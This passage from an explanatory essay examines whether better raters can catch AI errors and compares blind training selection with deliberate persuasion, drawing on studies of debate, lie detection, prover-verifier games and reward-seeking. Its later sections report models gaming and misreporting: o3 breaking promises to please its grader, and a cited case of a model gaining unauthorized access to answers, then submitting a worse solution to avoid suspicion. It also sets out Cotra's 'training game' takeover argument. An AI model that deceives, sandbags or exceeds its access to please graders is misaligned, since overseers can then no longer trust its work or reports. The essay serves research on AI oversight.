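After two rounds, the better raters miss half of the errors, as the original raters did at the start. But the model now makes 40 errors instead of 100, so only 20 get past the raters, whereas 50 would with the original raters. A developer who watched only the false positive rate might wrongly conclude that the remedy had stopped working.

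The benefit depends on correct answers replacing the errors that raters catch. On questions the model can't answer correctly, training would instead replace those errors with ones that raters miss. With enough training, raters would miss nearly all of the model's errors, as they did with the deliberate persuader's from the start.

Blind selection and deliberate persuasion therefore differ mainly in foresight and speed. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, ordinary training produced a model that misled people, though nobody had set out to train one. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four training games with loopholes, which models often learned to exploit without being told to.

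### People assigned to mislead

The best evidence on how people cope with a deliberate persuader comes from experiments with human persuaders. In a study by Michael and colleagues, judges answered questions about a story they couldn't read. In one part of the study, each judge relied on a single adviser who had read the story. Researchers assigned the adviser to argue for the right answer half the time and for a wrong one the other half. The judge knew this and could ask the adviser questions. Software marked the adviser's quotations from the story as genuine.

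Many of the advisers were experienced competitive debaters. When they argued for the wrong answer, they deceived judges 40% of the time. The researchers also used GPT-4, then a leading AI model, as an adviser. The 88% in the table is calculated from the judges' overall accuracy of 74%, assuming an even split between right and wrong advisers.

| Adviser | Judges accepted the right answer | Judges accepted the wrong answer | d′ | c |
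| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person | 88% | 40% | 1.4 | −0.5 |
| GPT-4 | 74% | 13% | 1.8 | +0.2 |

Judges could somewhat tell honest human advisers from dishonest ones, but they trusted both too much. Only 96 sessions had human advisers, so the true rate of deception could be about 14 percentage points higher or lower than 40%.

Judges caught GPT-4 more easily because it was bad at defending wrong answers. Michael and colleagues suggest this may be partly because it was trained to be helpful and honest. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its failures are weak evidence that judges would catch current models as easily.

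The judges already had versions of several remedies: feedback after every session, the scoring rule described earlier, and the chance to keep asking for evidence. Nobody tested judges without this help, so it may have prevented many more deceptions, but it clearly didn't prevent all of them. With human advisers, the judges' average score was −1.24, worse than the −1.00 they would have earned by immediately reporting 50% confidence every time. The penalty for extra rounds accounted for only about 0.2 points of the −1.24.

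The judges' mistakes also suggest which remedies would help. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the sessions where the judge chose wrongly, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. Rhetoric and style played a part in only 8% of those sessions, though a mistake could have several causes. Teaching these judges to discount a confident tone would have prevented few mistakes. Checking quotations wouldn't have helped much either, because the quotations were already genuine and the missing evidence was elsewhere in the story. A judge with the whole story and enough time could have found it.

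An opponent can also supply missing evidence that a judge couldn't get just by being more careful, because the opponent knows what the other side has left out and has a reason to point it out. When two people who had both read the story argued for opposite answers, judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% with a single adviser, and the sessions were about a third shorter. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the researchers added the single-adviser sessions partway through the study and the participants changed over time.

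### Lie detection

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from more than 24,000 people who judged whether statements were true or lies, without special training or equipment. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They believed 61% of true statements and 53% of lies, which gives a d′ of only 0.2, where 0 means no ability to distinguish the two.

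Professional experience seems to add little to people's ability to detect lies. Aamodt and Custer's *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?* (2006) found that professionals such as police officers were right about 56% of the time on average, compared with 54% for students. Training helps more. In *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (2016), Hauch and colleagues combined 30 studies and found that training raised accuracy by about a third of a standard deviation. People got better at detecting lies without getting noticeably worse at recognizing the truth, so they hadn't simply become more suspicious. Training on the content of what people say worked better than training on gestures or tone of voice.

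Raters of AI answers can sometimes check the facts, while people in most of these studies had only a short statement they couldn't check and had to decide whether the speaker was lying. A rater who can look up the length of Mercury's day doesn't need to detect deception to tell whether an answer about it is right. The research is more relevant to claims that raters can't verify in the time available. For those claims, professional experience with liars is unlikely to help much, and practice in judging content may help a little.

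### A model trained to mislead a checker

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained a model to solve grade-school math problems in either a helpful or a misleading role. In the helpful role, it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced a much smaller model, the checker. In the misleading role, it earned rewards for wrong solutions that convinced the checker. After each round, the researchers retrained the checker on solutions from earlier rounds, including ones that had fooled it.

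The wrong solutions became subtler. In one late example, the model correctly worked out that two people had 1,150 square feet to paint and that a gallon covered 400. It then calculated 1,150 / 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. The remaining steps followed correctly from that error, so the model concluded that they needed four gallons rather than three.

People with limited time also judged the later misleading solutions less accurately, although the model had been trained only against the small checker. This is weak evidence from a pilot study with ten raters, who had one minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month. The raters may have tired as the solutions became subtler, and Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed. They published its results as a chart without exact percentages. Their larger study, with 75 raters and 15,983 judgments, didn't include the misleading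 solutions. Its raters became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions as the model's training went on.

The experiments with checkers come closer to comparing blind selection with deliberate persuasion. In one version, Kirchner and colleagues gave the model no role and rewarded it only for convincing the checker, much as ordinary RLHF does. With enough training, the model could learn to convince the checker while getting more than 80% of its answers wrong. Learning to do this generally took longer against a retrained checker, as did training a model to mislead on purpose.

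The checker's size also mattered. When the checker was one-hundredth the size of the model, none of the three attacks on retrained checkers succeeded within 8,000 training steps. When it was one-thousandth the size, two of the three kept working until the fourth round of retraining. A better checker can therefore make it harder for a model to find convincing errors, whether or not the model is trying to mislead.

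Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, found an effect in the same direction with smaller models. Their misleading model received the correct answer in advance, so it could avoid it, but it still needed more training to fool the checker in the second round than in the first.

Neither study fully represents a deliberate persuader. Researchers gave the misleading models their goal, but the models still learned what fooled the checker by trial and error. A model that already understood its raters could skip much of that trial and error. It is also easier to retrain a checker on thousands of examples that fooled it than to retrain a person.

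No published experiment with human raters seems to test any of the four remedies against both blind and deliberate errors. Such an experiment could give the same questions to raters with and without a remedy. Some wrong answers would be a model's ordinary mistakes, and others would come from people or models asked to get an error approved. Half of these persuaders would know about the remedy. If the remedy failed only against that half, the problem would be that they had adapted to it. If it failed against all the persuaders, their errors might be harder to spot than ordinary mistakes.

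### Models that aim at a grader

A model can deliberately persuade its rater only if it represents that rater in some way. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested a related question, whether a model does what it believes its grader rewards even when its developers want something else. The grader in their study is an automated process that scores answers during training.

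A model that aims to please the grader behaves exactly like one that aims to do what the developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell the two apart, the researchers made copies of a model and trained them on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another learned the reverse. The documents described what each party wanted but not how AI models behaved, so the copies had no example to imitate.

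The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in one training run, which included no safety training. Each version then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, in a task where keeping the promise made the work harder to finish.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
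| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Beliefs about the grader changed the late version's behavior far more. A second test, on falsifying reports, gave a similar result. The researchers also tested harmless preferences, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Over the training run, the model increasingly followed the grader's preferences when they conflicted with those of users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When the documents described a conflict between two of those other sources, its choices changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that the late version was just better at following whatever it had read.

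Training a model to cheat on tests has a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues measured how much the grader's supposed preference shifted a model's choice between two ways of writing code. The average shift was 33 percentage points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for a version that other researchers had trained to cheat. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the average shift rose from 2 to 15 points.

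Seeking a grader's approval is different from deceiving the grader. The late version of o3 deceived the supervisor to give the grader what it believed the grader wanted. It didn't have to get an error past the grader, and the experiment didn't test whether it knew what the grader would miss. The same version kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed honesty would be rewarded. A model like this may be reliably honest only where its raters can recognize and reward honesty, so better raters would still improve its behavior.

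Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's documentation of its Claude Mythos model that comes closer to deceiving a rater. After gaining unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, the model deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It predicted what a checker would notice and changed its work to avoid suspicion. We can't tell from one case how common this is, but at least one recent model has done it.

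The o3 result may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, but did not find the effect. This was one person's course project, so the difference could come from the model, its training or the way the test was run.

Variety in the training tasks may be one reason some training produces models that seek reward. A trick that works on one kind of task earns rewards only there, but working out what the grader will reward helps on almost every task. Suppose each relevant training step makes a habit 10% more common, and a model starts out 1,000 times as likely to use a task-specific trick as to think about the grader. If all 100 steps use the same kind of task, both habits grow equally and the trick stays 1,000 times as common. If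 the steps are spread evenly over ten kinds of task, each trick grows only 2.6-fold, while thinking about the grader grows almost 14,000-fold and ends up about five times as common as any one trick.

*Physics of RL* presents a mathematical toy model with the same tendency, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking take over even if it starts out very rare. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a formal measure of which training pressures make a trait more common. It likewise predicts that, for the same computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

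Under this account, blind selection can spread a habit of thinking about the grader. The equation that Soubki and colleagues use for traits such as confident prose applies to this habit too. A model could therefore become a deliberate persuader without anyone, including the model, directing the process toward that result.

### Could better raters teach a model to study them?

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, made a more pessimistic argument in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). She imagined a very capable model that learns from human feedback on many kinds of tasks and understands that it is in training. It could do well by being honest and helpful, or by "playing the training game", which means doing whatever it expects to earn the most reward.

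The two approaches produce the same answers when raters reward honesty, but the second gets more reward when raters make mistakes. Better raters make fewer mistakes, but they can penalize only the deceptions they notice. A model that predicts what they will notice avoids the penalty, and it has to understand careful raters better to predict them. Better feedback could therefore teach a capable model more about its raters without making it honest.

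Højmark and colleagues also argue that the usual remedy for a model that has learned the wrong goal may fail if the model can predict its grader. The remedy is to train the model on cases where the right and wrong goals lead to different behavior, but a model that correctly predicts the grader gets the reward in those cases too.

One answer to Cotra is that better raters reduce the scoring advantage of playing the training game, and small changes in that advantage can matter a lot. Suppose a model starts out 100 times as likely to be honest as to play the training game, and β is 0.25. If playing the game scores 2 points higher on average, the formula for a trained model gives a 97% chance that it plays the game after training. If better raters cut the advantage to half a point, the chance is only 7%. Real training won't follow this formula exactly, and treating a whole approach as a single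 answer is a simplification. But the example shows why raters who still make some mistakes may be good enough. The same calculation supports Cotra's view if the model predicts its raters well enough to keep the advantage large.

Developers can also change what a model learns from a reward it shouldn't have received. In inoculation prompting, they tell the model during training that it may exploit flaws in the grading. A model that does so is following instructions, so the reward is less likely to teach it to please the grader against its developers' wishes. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* says it is far from certain that models will come to seek reward, partly because methods like this can help well-intentioned models score nearly as well as reward-seeking ones. Højmark and colleagues consider the method only a partial solution because it can still lead to unwanted behavior in new situations.

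Using worse raters wouldn't reliably keep a model from learning about people's blind spots either, because it can learn a great deal about them from the text it reads before anyone rates its answers. A model also needs to understand its readers to be helpful, since a beginner needs a different explanation than a specialist does. The danger is that the model will use that understanding to hide errors, and raters who miss more errors reward it more for doing so.

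The experiments so far can't show how much a model learns about its raters from better feedback. The versions of o3 differed in how much training they had received, and nobody varied the quality of the feedback. To test Cotra's argument directly, researchers would have to train one copy of a capable model with better raters and another with worse raters, then change what each copy believes about who will rate it next. If the copy with better raters made fewer errors but changed its answers more in response to those beliefs, she would be right that better feedback had also taught it to tailor its answers to its raters.
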